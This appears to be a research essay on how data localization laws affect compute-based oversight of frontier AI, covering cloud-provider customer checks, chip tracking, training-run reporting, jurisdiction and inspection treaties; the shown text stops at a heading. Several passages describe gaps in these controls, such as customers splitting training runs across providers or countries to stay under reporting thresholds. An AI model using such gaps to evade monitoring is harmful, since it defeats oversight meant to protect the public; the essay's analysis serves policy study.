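# Data localization laws and the feasibility of tracking frontier compute

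## Data localization, frontier compute and the tools for overseeing it

Data localization laws require organisations to store or process certain data inside a particular country. Governments pass them to protect privacy, to keep company records within reach of tax and banking regulators, to shield sensitive information from other states and, increasingly, to build up a domestic computing industry. Although the laws regulate data rather than hardware, they affect where companies put their computers, because data has to be stored and processed on physical machines.

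Over the past few years, researchers and governments have also been developing ways to supervise advanced AI through the hardware it needs. This approach, called compute-based oversight ("compute" means computing power), has three main tools: customer checks by companies that rent out computing power, records of where exported AI chips have gone, and requirements to report very large training runs. All three depend on someone being able to find the chips, identify who is using them and learn that a training run took place. That is easiest when the machines are in a few countries and belong to a few companies. If localization laws spread them over more countries, a regulator may have to gather information from more jurisdictions. But a country that gains data centres also gains the power to inspect them, so it isn't clear that the spread would be bad for oversight. It is also unclear whether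 localization laws move the relevant machines at all.

### What the laws require

Data localization has no agreed definition. *A preliminary mapping of data localisation measures* (Lopez-Gonzalez, Casalini and Porras, 2022), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses the term only for explicit requirements to store or process data domestically. Other writers also include transfer restrictions, which let data leave a country only under conditions such as an approved destination, a standard contract or a permit. The broader definition is more useful for studying where computers are placed, provided it includes only those transfer restrictions strict enough to keep data in the country in practice. Data residency means that data stays, or is contractually promised to stay, in a stated place, whether or not a law requires it. A bank may buy residency from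 a cloud company simply because its customers like it.

Explicit localization duties differ considerably. Sweden's Accounting Act requires firms to keep their accounting records in Sweden for seven years but allows them to send copies and process the data anywhere. Australia's law on electronic health records also requires domestic storage, and it allows the data to leave only in defined cases, such as when a registered healthcare provider overseas needs it. China's Cybersecurity Law requires operators of "critical information infrastructure" to store important data in China, and Lopez-Gonzalez and colleagues class it with the measures that prohibit transfers except by ad hoc permission. An intermediate variant allows data to be processed abroad but requires it to be returned afterwards for storage.

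Data localization laws differ in the computing hardware they require. A duty to keep a local copy requires storage, while a duty to process data locally requires processors and, if an AI model does the processing, AI chips. Lopez-Gonzalez and colleagues counted 92 explicit localization measures in 39 countries by 2021, two thirds of which combined a storage duty with a ban on transfers. In *Economic Implications of Data Regulation*, Andrenelli, Bekkers and colleagues (2026) estimate that if every economy required local storage but let data flow freely, real GDP would hardly change (up 0.04 per cent), whereas storage duties plus transfer bans in every sector would cut it by 4.6 per cent. The second estimate is uncertain because some of their cost figures came from a business questionnaire with few responses, but the gap between the two is very wide.

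In the OECD's *Trade and Cross-Border Data Flows* (2019), Casalini and López González drew up a seven-level scale that ranks rules by how hard they make it to send personal data abroad. Kässi and Lehdonvirta applied the scale to national laws around the world in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (2026). They report that by 2024 some 172 countries and autonomous regions had rules that restrict or complicate such transfers.

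| Level | What a company must do to send personal data abroad | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; there is no rule | Afghanistan, Bangladesh |
| 1 | Nothing in advance, but it answers for later misuse | Canada, Hong Kong |
| 2 | Judge for itself whether the destination protects the data well enough, or rely on consent, a contract or a similar ground | Australia, India, Mexico |
| 3 | Send to a country that a public authority has approved, or rely on approved contract terms, consent or a similar ground | Japan, United States |
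| 4 | As at level 3, and also ensure that the recipient follows the sender's rules | European Union, United Kingdom |
| 5 | Send to an approved country, or get a permit | Russia, Saudi Arabia |
| 6 | Get a permit for every transfer | China, Egypt |

The country placings are approximate. Kässi and Lehdonvirta had a language model read each country's main privacy statute and assign a level, then checked a large sample by hand. A single level cannot show that a country has strict rules for health records and loose rules for everything else, and the OECD scale was not designed to rate whole countries. Newer OECD work also groups transfer rules into four categories, 0 to 3, and grades localization separately, so "category 3" in one document does not mean the same thing as "level 3" in another.

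The scale relates to hardware because, in Kässi and Lehdonvirta's model, a stricter level acts like a higher minimum share of computing that firms must do domestically for the data in question. That share is close to zero at level 1 and could approach 100% at level 6. The scale leaves out non-personal data such as industrial or mapping records. In *A Preliminary Mapping of Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Flow of Non-Personal Data*, López González, Del Giovane and Ferencz (2025) found a further 124 measures covering such data and judged over half of them likely to hinder trade.

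### Chips, clusters and the companies that run them

Advanced AI runs on specialised chips, often called GPUs or accelerators, that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Computation is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the size of a training run in total FLOP. US export rules use a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of about 16,000.

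A cluster is a set of such chips joined by fast links so that they can work on one job. A data centre is the building or campus that houses clusters and supplies their power and cooling. Frontier compute means the large clusters of advanced chips that train and run the most capable models. The research organisation Epoch AI compares sites with different hardware by counting H100-equivalents. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. The record for a single site rose from about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 to about 760,000 in late May 2026, and Epoch AI puts the doubling time at seven months. World capacity had already passed 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, so the largest site held at most about a twentieth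 of the total.

Large AI data centers are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest one in November, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts, more than the average power draw of the city of San Diego. Epoch estimates capacity from satellite images, permits and visible cooling equipment, and expects about four in five estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

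Finding a data centre does not show who is responsible for what happens in it. The operator is the company that runs the data centre or sells cloud services from it. The host country is where the data centre stands, and the home country is where the operator has its headquarters. The customer may be another company. At Sines in Portugal, for example, Epoch lists Nscale as the owner and Microsoft as the user.

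### Why training clusters together and inference need not

To train a model, chips process a huge body of data in small steps and adjust the model's internal numbers after each one. All the chips need the updated numbers before they can go on, so they exchange data constantly. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains that the more chips take part in a run, the more data has to move between them each second. Slow links leave expensive hardware idle, which is the main technical reason developers have put training in one place.

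In 2024 it was still reasonable to write that training a large model required chips at a single location, but a training run can now span several buildings. Li, Golden and colleagues (2026) report in *ScaleAcross Explorer* that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 across several. Some methods split a single calculation among many chips, which must then exchange data constantly, so Meta keeps that work inside one zone of a building. Between buildings it uses data parallelism, in which each group of chips processes its own share of the training data and the groups then combine their updates to the model. Much of this combining can happen while other calculations are running, so the delay between buildings slows training less. Only 11.3 per cent of the traffic crossed between buildings.

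Meta's buildings are tens of kilometres apart or more, and Li and colleagues expect power shortages to push future sites more than 200 kilometres from each other, which is further than Brussels is from Amsterdam. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* judges a run over 23 sites on a 4,800-kilometre fibre network technically feasible. Developers still seem to prefer giant campuses, which Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* takes as a sign that distance makes training much less efficient. Training over the ordinary internet is growing about twentyfold a year, but Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* finds it unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade. Frontier training therefore remains concentrated because that is more efficient, and less and less because it is technically necessary.

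Inference means running a finished model to answer users' questions. Each request needs only the chips that hold one copy of the model, and the copies don't need to exchange data, so an operator can put one in Frankfurt and another in Mumbai with little loss. Localization rules affect inference directly because it processes data that users enter, such as medical notes and bank records. They affect training only to the extent that they cover the training data.

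*Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites a census of public cloud GPUs that sorts countries into a "Compute North" with enough hardware to develop AI, a "Compute South" that can mostly just run it, and a "Compute Desert" that can do neither. Even if localization moves inference rather than training, oversight focused mostly on training can't safely ignore it, because the same chips can serve users one month and train a model the next, and the two uses may look much alike from outside the building.

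### The tools, and the companies in the middle

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual case for overseeing AI through hardware. Large training runs need physical facilities that draw a lot of power, so others can detect them. Governments can withhold advanced chips through export controls and licences. Computing operations can also be counted, unlike the quality of an algorithm.

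*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of how this might work day to day. It proposed that compute providers serve as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks do in efforts to stop money laundering. A provider would protect the models on its machines, record how much compute each customer used, verify what customers said about their work and, where the law provided for it, cut off those who broke the rules. It could do much of this without reading anyone's data. Its billing records already show how many chips a customer had and for how long, and multiplying these figures by the speed of the chips gives an upper limit on the size of any training run. The account is now partly out of date because its case study was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January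 2025. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) still lists the same four roles for providers.

A know-your-customer (KYC) check requires the compute provider to establish who the customer is, who ultimately owns that customer and, in some versions, what the computing is for. The provider keeps this information and gives it to a government on lawful request, or unprompted once the customer's use passes a set amount. Under rules the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 to carry out the Biden order, American providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify every foreign customer and report foreign customers' large training runs to the department. The main weakness is poor coordination, because a customer that one provider turns away, or that wants to stay under the reporting threshold, can split its work among several providers or countries.

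Chip tracking places the duty on those who make, sell and hold the chips. It produces a verifiable record of where chips are and who holds them, which would naturally go to the export-control authority of the country that licensed the sale. The evidence can come from inspections, certification of data centres or location signals sent by the chips. Heim and colleagues mention a simpler version, a registry to which companies would report each sale and transfer of advanced chips. Export controls depend on officials being able to check who is using a chip after the sale and notice if it has been diverted through a third country, but Ansari points out that the controls provide no way to do either. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (November 2026) repeats an earlier list of open technical problems that includes verifying where chips are and what they are computing.

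Training-run reporting mainly requires developers to tell a government about any run that uses more than a set amount of computation. The EU's AI Act attaches extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and developers must notify the European Commission. The Biden order set its threshold at 10^26 and required that reports of these runs, along with the location of any very large cluster, go to the Commerce Department. Heim and colleagues estimated that 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 H100 chips running for 90 days at 34 per cent of their peak speed. On the same assumptions, a site with 760,000 H100-equivalents would take about a week. Ansari's main worry is that governments have had to trust what developers report. Neither the EU nor the US set up an independent technical way to check whether a reported figure was right or whether a developer had left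 a run unreported.

### Territory and nationality

Each of these tools depends on a government having the legal authority to give a company orders. International law offers two main grounds for that authority, and a data centre on Batam, an Indonesian island across the strait from Singapore, illustrates both. The site belongs to Oracle, an American cloud company, and Epoch AI estimates that it had computing capacity equivalent to about 84,000 H100s in the spring of 2026.

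Under the territorial principle, Indonesia can claim authority over whatever happens at the site because it is on Indonesian soil, regardless of who owns the machines. The United States can also claim authority because Oracle is an American company, and the nationality principle lets a state regulate its own citizens and firms even when they act abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) calls an operator in this position a jurisdictional hook, since its home country can exercise authority over a foreign site through it. American law already makes some use of this. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 because US authorities had struggled to obtain data that American providers held in foreign data centres.

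In practice, the two governments can find out different things. Indonesia could send an inspector to Batam to count the chips, and Washington could order Oracle to name the customer. An outsider with satellite pictures can do neither. Epoch's entry for the site lists its location, owner and estimated capacity, but leaves the user column blank. If the customer were from a third country, that country would have a nationality claim of its own, and so might the countries whose residents' data the site holds.

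Richardson and colleagues stress that a claim becomes control only if the government can enforce its orders, the company cooperates and existing treaties allow it. Host countries know this, which is part of the appeal of sovereign clouds, services designed to keep data, staff or legal control within one country or region. How much control these services provide depends on how they are set up. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty, which concerns compliance and data location, from operational sovereignty, which concerns who actually controls the system. A government can have legal sovereignty without operational sovereignty if a foreign vendor still holds the encryption keys.

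A host country can also pass a blocking provision, which forbids or limits handing data held on its territory to a foreign government. Suppose Indonesia had one that covered customer records. If the US government ordered Oracle to say who was renting the chips on Batam, Indonesian law would forbid Oracle to answer. Oracle would have to break one country's law or the other's, and would probably choose based on where it had more to lose.

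## Three views of what localization does to oversight

Few people have written about data localization and compute-based oversight together. Trade lawyers and economists argue over whether governments should be free to keep data within their borders, mostly with privacy, tax and commerce in mind. AI governance researchers ask how a government could learn what happens inside a data centre, and they usually take its location as given. Combining premises from the two debates gives three positions: localization hinders oversight, it helps, or it makes little difference to frontier compute. Each has a decent case, but hardly anyone has defended one in full.

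### The case that it hinders

This position reflects the perspective of an overseer outside the country, such as the US Commerce Department, which has to get its information from wherever the machines are.

1. Localization laws lead companies to put computing in more countries than they otherwise would.
2. Some of that computing goes to smaller local operators, each of which answers to its own national regulator.
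3. Local law then stops these operators from sending customer and usage records to an overseer abroad.
4. An overseer with partial records from many countries can't reliably tell who is renting large amounts of compute or add up what one customer has used.

S&P Global, a financial information company, asserts the first premise, that residency and processing requirements "necessitate localized infrastructure", but offers no measurement. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, provides some testimony from interviews in 2023 and 2024 with ten people from policy, research and cloud companies. One interviewee said that public bodies and large companies in Europe already needed to train models on the level of GPT-4 with data that could not leave Europe. The interviewee assumed that the big cloud companies were meeting this demand but did not claim to know.

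Cloud computing has spread. The same researchers' census of October 2023 found chips suited to AI development in 17 countries, and a later count, reported in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, found training infrastructure in 24. But the later count seems to include European providers that the earlier one omitted, so part of the rise may come from counting more companies. Neither count shows that localization laws caused the spread.

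The second premise has some support in European policy. According to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*, the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act aims to keep non-EU providers from running cloud infrastructure for sensitive workloads, which would move work from Amazon or Microsoft to French or German firms. An ordinary localization law restricts where data is kept but leaves open who owns the data center. American companies have adapted to such laws, and Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveys products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI that give customers more domestic control over computing and data. S&P Global adds that European providers such as OVHcloud and IONOS lack the scale and AI capabilities of the American platforms. A customer who needs thousands of AI chips therefore has good reason to stay with an American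 company and ask it to build locally. For AI compute, the second premise looks like the weakest of the four.

The third premise is stronger. Heim and colleagues warned that reporting on foreign customers raises cross-border privacy problems and might drive those customers elsewhere. The obstacle also extends to non-personal data. *The Digital Trade Data Heist* (Rangel, Vipra and Wallach, 2026) points to Article 32 of the EU's Data Act, which is meant to prevent foreign governments from getting non-personal data held in the EU where that would conflict with EU or national law. A record of how many chips a company rented, and for how long, could well be data of this kind.

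Some records will stay in the country even without a localization law. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes services that confine inference to a chosen region, which four vendors, including Amazon, Anthropic and Google, already sell. Its definition includes keeping the audit logs in the same jurisdiction. A log kept in Frankfurt is subject to any German or EU rule against sending a copy to Washington, though storing it there does not by itself prohibit the transfer.

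On the fourth premise, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) argued that the United States could exert broad influence through its own scheme, but that the scheme would need consistent international standards to work in the long run. This concern is about rules differing between countries, and localization is only one way that can happen.

Heim and colleagues come closest to holding the whole position, but they wrote about American providers reporting on foreign customers and did not blame localization laws. They also suggested a workaround in which a provider would report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based. This could work between, say, the United States and Germany, but not for a customer in a country whose government won't cooperate.

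### The case that it helps

Now take the position of the government that gets the data centre.

1. A state can enforce its rules most reliably against people and machines on its own soil.
2. Localization brings computing onto the soil of states that had little of it.
3. Those states can then demand permits, registration, inspections or audits from companies that they could previously only ask.
4. As more governments gain these powers, oversight of AI depends less on the few countries that control chips and host the largest clusters.

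Lehdonvirta and colleagues are the main holders of the first and third premises. They call territorial jurisdiction the most enforceable kind, and one that small states have as well as large ones. A case that Rangel and colleagues recount shows what a regulator is up against without it. French, Dutch, Italian and Greek authorities imposed multimillion-euro penalties on Clearview, an American facial recognition company, and ordered it to delete data. Clearview refused, on the ground that it had no place of business and no customers in the EU. If it had kept its servers in Lyon, French officials would have had something to seize. (Rangel and colleagues tell the story to make a point about trade rules.)

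Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that a host government could use its power to require developers to have their algorithms and data sets audited and certified before training starts. No country they describe does this, but Norway has taken a smaller step by requiring data centre operators to register with the government and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads.

Permits could also give governments a means of oversight. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) endorses a proposal to relax US federal permitting for large clusters if the resulting data centres meet strict cybersecurity requirements. It rejects compute governance as a basis for overseeing frontier AI domestically, so it doesn't support this position. Even so, it accepts that a government can attach conditions to permission to build.

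Kässi and Lehdonvirta somewhat support the second premise. They conclude that states can use data transfer laws to limit how exposed data-intensive activities are to foreign territorial jurisdictions, but they were writing about jurisdiction in general and did not address AI oversight.

The fourth premise is mostly an inference. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes in a footnote that only a handful of countries, concentrated in the Global North, practise compute governance. Ansari expects chip-importing states to resist hardware controls that give other countries leverage over them. It seems plausible to infer from this that these states would cooperate more willingly in a system where they had their own registers and inspectors, but this conclusion appears in neither work.

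Rangel and colleagues defend the related freedom to localize, arguing that states need to keep the power to regulate where companies store and send data, partly because nobody yet knows what AI rules will be necessary. Trade agreements can take that power away. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada forbids each government to make local computing facilities a condition of doing business, and this ban lacks the specific public-policy exception that the agreement provides for its rule on data transfers. A country bound by such terms would struggle to make the second premise true by law. However, the AI rules that Rangel and colleagues have in mind concern training data, and they don't claim that localization would help track chips.

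The first of two objections to this case is that a government may not need the data centre. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) studies places that host no frontier developer and finds that their leverage comes from their markets, regional influence and regulatory activity. These give them some say over how companies deploy models and what developers have to demonstrate. The EU, for instance, can set conditions for selling a model in Europe wherever the developer trained it.

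The other objection is that having a data centre in the country may not be enough for oversight. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) accepts that localization mandates "may offer regulatory oversight" but points out that the country still depends on foreign cloud services and pre-trained models. Stanford HAI similarly finds that commercial sovereignty products often rearrange a country's dependencies. Richardson and colleagues also note that maximising control over data centres can conflict with attracting private investment. A government that competed hard for a data centre may therefore hesitate to use its new powers to inspect it.

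### The case that it makes little difference

Both of the previous cases assume that localization laws move machines that matter for overseeing frontier AI. A third position denies it.

1. Localization laws mostly cover personal data and the records of particular sectors, such as banking and health, so they bear on inference much more than on frontier training.
2. Developers build frontier clusters where they can get very large amounts of power and capital quickly.
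3. Chip supply and export policy determine which countries can have such clusters at all.
4. So the frontier clusters would stand in roughly the same places if governments repealed every localization law.

The second premise has the widest support. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* argues that compute can't move freely because power, cooling, latency and reliability all limit where it can go. In early 2025, Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* compared how much generating capacity countries had added over five years beyond what their growing demand required. The surplus added in the United States could supply about 90 terawatt-hours a year, three times as much as Germany's, while China's could supply more than 400, a difference too large for any data protection statute to make up.

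One of Lehdonvirta and colleagues' informants said that very few cloud customers do groundbreaking AI development, so a provider would rather build a few huge sites than copy them everywhere. Developers outside the United States could usually send their training work there without losing much performance.

S&P Global also supports this view, since it thinks access to energy is becoming decisive for whether a country can have its own compute. This is consistent with its other position, because a law can create demand for a local data centre that the local grid can't supply.

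Richardson and colleagues found US-designed GPUs in every AI project outside the United States for which they had hardware information. That gives Washington a direct say over where clusters go, which it tried to use in January 2025. According to Rhodium Group, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework would have required American cloud companies to keep at least half of their computing capacity in the United States and to put no more than 7 per cent in any one country of the middle tier, which covered most of the world. The Trump administration later rescinded the framework, but it shows how an export rule can set the location of compute by quota, which a privacy law never does.

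*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites an estimate that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, and adds that almost every other state gets its frontier AI through cloud services and programming interfaces. The estimate suggests that most of the clusters are in those two countries, but it doesn't establish this, because an American company's cluster in Brazil might count as under American control.

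None of these works argues that localization laws have no effect on compute. Rhodium Group wrote about US policy, and *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* covers what countries need to run AI independently. The conclusion in the fourth premise comes from combining their emphasis on power and chips with the limited scope of most localization laws.

The European informant's account of training on data that could not leave Europe is a partial exception to the first premise, but a small one now that GPT-4 has fallen far behind the frontier. Inference is a bigger problem. Rhodium Group thought inference might soon dwarf training as a source of demand. If it does, localization laws will affect a growing share of all AI chips, even if they never change where frontier models are trained.

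### Help for whom?

The first two positions can both be right because they concern different overseers. Suppose an American cloud company runs AI models for Brazilian hospitals from Virginia, and Brazil then passes a law requiring those models to run in Brazil. The table shows what might happen next from three points of view.

| What happens | Brazil, the host country | The United States, the operator's home country | An international inspection body |
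|---|---|---|---|
| The company moves the work to a new site near São Paulo | Gains the power to inspect and license the site | Loses territorial authority but can still give the company orders | Has another site to cover and another government to deal with |
| A Brazilian operator takes over the site | Gains again, because the operator has no foreign home government | Has to rely mainly on export controls | Sees little change if Brazil already cooperates |
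| Brazil forbids operators to send customer records abroad | Keeps its own access | Loses the records unless the two governments make an agreement | Loses them too, unless Brazil grants an exception |
| Brazil signs a treaty that allows inspections | Gives up some control over the site | May learn more than it could have from the operator alone | Gets access that no operator could have granted |

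The second row is probably the worst case for the United States. Richardson and colleagues find that where no American company operates a data centre, the US government has few regulatory backups to export controls and would have to work through agreements with the host country. For the host, the same situation removes a foreign government's influence, which may have been the purpose of its law.

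An international body has different interests from either. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would gather AI chips into declared facilities, where inspectors could verify their presence and use. Its backers would be wary of anything that scattered chips over many small sites. But the paper also notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, so inspectors could still monitor many sites if the host governments declare them and allow access.

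Getting that consent can take a long time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up Cold War arms control until the agreements of the early 1970s, which relied on satellites and other remote methods. It proposes inspecting only the largest clusters, perhaps by checking randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with remote monitoring. Moving hospital inference to São Paulo would hardly affect such a system, but moving a frontier cluster to a country that refused inspections would be a serious problem.

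### Where the views part

Most of the disagreement comes down to four points, and the evidence on each is different.

1. *Whether the laws move frontier compute.* The first two positions need at least some movement, and the third denies it. They may be talking about different machines: a law could fill a country with inference chips and leave every large training cluster where it was. Kässi and Lehdonvirta found that tighter transfer laws had no measurable effect on data centre openings in most countries, but they were counting data centres of all kinds.

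2. *Who has authority over the compute afterwards.* The case that localization helps assumes that the host country gains real power, and the case that it hinders assumes that outsiders lose it. Neither follows from a change of address alone. *Beyond Training* cites a division of compute sovereignty into three levels: the territory where the machines stand, the nationality of the provider and the nationality of the chip vendor. When an American company moves Nvidia chips from Virginia to São Paulo, only the territory changes.

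3. *Whether oversight records may cross borders.* If they may not, an outside overseer is in trouble even where the host government supervises its data centres well. This also matters for the case that localization helps. A host can use its own registers without sharing them, but they won't expose a customer who splits its work among several countries. More governments with good records add up to better oversight only if some of those records travel.

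4. *Whether more sites make chips and training runs harder to account for.* The draft treaty favours centralization partly because intelligence agencies probably know where the large AI data centres are already, though it concedes that centralization might not be strictly necessary if there were other ways to monitor chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests some. Whistleblower programmes could still work if developers split their work over fairly small clusters, and so could chain-of-custody checks, which follow chips from one holder to the next. Chips and training runs may come apart here. An inspector can count the chips at each site separately, but to measure a training run that spans several sites, someone has to know that the computing at all of them belongs to the same run.

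## Whether localization laws move AI compute

No study appears to have measured how localization laws affect AI chips. The nearest evidence covers data centres of every kind, and most of it comes from Kässi and Lehdonvirta, who studied whether companies opened more data centres in a country after it tightened its rules on sending personal data abroad. Companies probably did in some richer, consumer-heavy economies. Applying that result to the clusters that train frontier models requires several more inferences, and the later ones look weak.

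### Data centres before and after the laws

Because countries tightened their rules in different years, Kässi and Lehdonvirta could compare them using a staggered-adoption event study. For countries that tightened their laws in 2018, for example, the method compares the change in yearly openings minus closures with the change in countries that had not yet acted. It does the same for every other year's adopters and averages the results. Countries that acted earlier don't serve as comparisons, because companies there may still be responding. A law counts as tight if it is at level 4 or higher on the OECD scale, which means at least as strict as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The data on openings and closures come from S&P Global's property records and cover 2010 to 2024.

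The paper has two versions with noticeably different numbers. Kässi and Lehdonvirta's January 2026 version covers 195 countries, 63 of which had adopted a tight law. Their April revision, which replaces those figures, covers 158 countries, 71 of them adopters. The table gives the estimated number of extra data centres a year after a country tightened its law, with the standard error in brackets.

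| Group of countries | January version | April revision |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.834 (1.247) | +0.680 (0.965) |
| GDP above the median | +1.195 (0.339) | +1.045 (0.578) |
| GDP below the median | −0.164 (0.170) | +0.005 (0.044) |
| Population above the median | +1.286 (0.698) | +1.123 (1.494) |
| Industries closer to the consumer | +0.608 (0.239) | +1.325 (0.664) |

An estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance. The average estimate for all countries is well below that threshold in both versions, and the April figure is compatible with anything from one fewer data centre a year to two or three more. For richer countries, the January version showed a solid increase of about 40 per cent over the earlier average, but in April this shrank to 22 per cent and was significant only at the 10 per cent level. The clearest result in the April version is a rise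 of about a third in data centre openings in economies whose industries sell mostly to consumers, and so presumably handle a lot of personal data.

Even that result is fragile. Kässi and Lehdonvirta tested six subgroups, which raises the chance of finding something by luck. When they corrected for this, the results for the consumer-facing group and the richer group no longer stayed significant. Both were significant when they also capped the most extreme values, which matter a great deal in these data because 68 per cent of the country-years had no openings and one had 189.

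There is also some noise in how the laws are coded. The revision moves the United States from level 3 to level 0, and India from level 2 to level 1. A human reviewer agreed with the language model on all 20 laws in a random sample, but the two most different versions of the model's instructions gave the same answer on whether a law reached level 4 only 86 per cent of the time. Kässi and Lehdonvirta argue that errors like these would make a real effect look smaller than it is, which is right if the errors are random.

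Their other checks make it more believable that the laws contributed to the openings. Cryptocurrency mining sites don't process personal data, but they benefit from the same cheap power and industrial policy as other data centres. If a general push for digital investment explained the results, crypto sites should have multiplied too, but they didn't. The estimates also grow as the definition of a tight law moves from level 3 to level 4 to level 5, although few countries reach level 5. Adopters and non-adopters were on similar paths before the laws changed. Kässi and Lehdonvirta acknowledge that a government might still tighten its law just as it expects a wave of investment, which these checks can't rule out. The EU countries among the adopters also share a single law, so something peculiar to Europe could be mistaken for an effect of the GDPR.

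The new sites don't seem to have reduced openings in neighbouring countries. Kässi and Lehdonvirta added up openings in the rest of each adopter's region and found no change around the year of the law. This is a bit puzzling, because work that moves into one country has to leave another. The loss may be spread too thinly to detect, or it may fall outside the region, which the test doesn't cover. They think long-distance moves are unlikely because a signal takes more than 80 to 100 milliseconds to travel between continents, against less than 20 within a region. This reasoning works for online services but is weak for training, because no user is waiting for a reply.

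The April revision also measures power capacity, which is a slightly more direct measure of hardware. In the consumer-facing economies, annual new capacity rose by 78.7 megawatts, from an average of 17.3 before the laws. This estimate is probably too high, because the database records each site's latest known capacity and so counts later expansions as if they were built in the opening year. The standard error is also oddly small, at 6.3 megawatts, compared with 32.3 for all countries. Even if the estimate is right, the increase is only about a sixteenth of the power of the largest AI data centre now running.

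*Regulating the cloud*, a master's thesis that Lehdonvirta supervised and Kässi advised, used a similar method but looked only at the giant cloud companies' availability zones, groups of data centres that customers can select as a unit. It found no evidence that stricter transfer laws led to more zones in the full sample, in middle- and high-income countries or in the largest economies. The thesis attributes this to energy, economies of scale and existing networks, and to the companies' ability to comply through contracts and reorganisation without moving machines. This may be the more relevant result for AI, since Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

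### How local compute can rise while total compute falls

Research on the GDPR seems at first to suggest that privacy law discourages building data centres, because it makes firms compute less. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of records from a global cloud provider and finds that EU firms cut their data storage by 26 per cent and their data processing by 15 per cent relative to similar American firms. It estimates that the GDPR acted like a 22 per cent increase in the cost of data.

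Kässi and Lehdonvirta's answer is a model in which the law works as a quota. A firm makes a digital product from computing, C, and data, D, and its output is C^α · log(1 + D^γ). The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, so each extra unit of computing adds less than the one before. The firm can rent computing abroad at a price pR or use computing at home at a price pL, and it also pays a fixed cost to set up at home. The law requires it to do at least a share w of its computing at home. (They write this share as ω.)

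If home computing is the cheaper option, the firm already does everything at home and the law changes nothing. If it is dearer, the firm does exactly the minimum, and its average price per unit becomes

p = pR + (pL − pR)w.

The firm adds computing until the last unit earns no more than it costs, which makes its total use proportional to p^(−1/(1−α)). A stricter law raises the price p and so lowers the total. Local computing is a share w of that total, and it rises if w grows faster than the total shrinks.

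Suppose α is 0.5, remote computing costs 1, local computing costs 1.2, and a new law raises the required share from 20 to 40 per cent. The results below set the firm's original total at 100.

| | w = 0.2 | w = 0.4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per unit | 1.04 | 1.08 | +4% |
| Total compute | 100 | 92.7 | −7% |
| Compute at home | 20 | 37.1 | +85% |
| Compute abroad | 80 | 55.6 | −30% |

So Demirer and colleagues could be right that firms computed less, and Kässi and Lehdonvirta could also be right that more of the computing happened domestically. For computing to fall by 15 per cent in the same example, local computing would have to cost about 46 per cent more than remote computing, and local use would still rise by 70 per cent. The comparison is loose because the GDPR made data more expensive to handle in many ways unrelated to location.

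A stricter law can reduce local computing if the price gap is wide enough. Tightening the law increases local computing only when pR(1 − α + αw) > αw · pL. With α at 0.5 and w at 0.4, local computing would have to cost more than three and a half times as much as remote computing before further tightening reduced it. When firms respond more strongly to price, a smaller gap is enough. At an α of 0.9, total compute in the example falls by 31 per cent and local compute rises by only 37 per cent.

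The model also fits the pattern across countries. The response grows with the size of the market, which makes the fixed cost easier to recover, and with how much the firm's revenue depends on data. A small country with expensive power may get the compliance costs and no data centre. But Kässi and Lehdonvirta built the model to account for results they already had, so this fit isn't independent support. They then tested a further prediction, that the response should be larger where local computing is cheaper, and found that it held when they used electricity generation as a stand-in for cost. However, countries that generate a lot of electricity also tend to have high GDP, so the test may just reflect the effect of GDP again.

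If the pattern is real, it matters for oversight because transfer laws are adding data centres mainly in large, wealthy economies that already have some, and hardly any in poorer states with few inspectors.

### From data centres to frontier training

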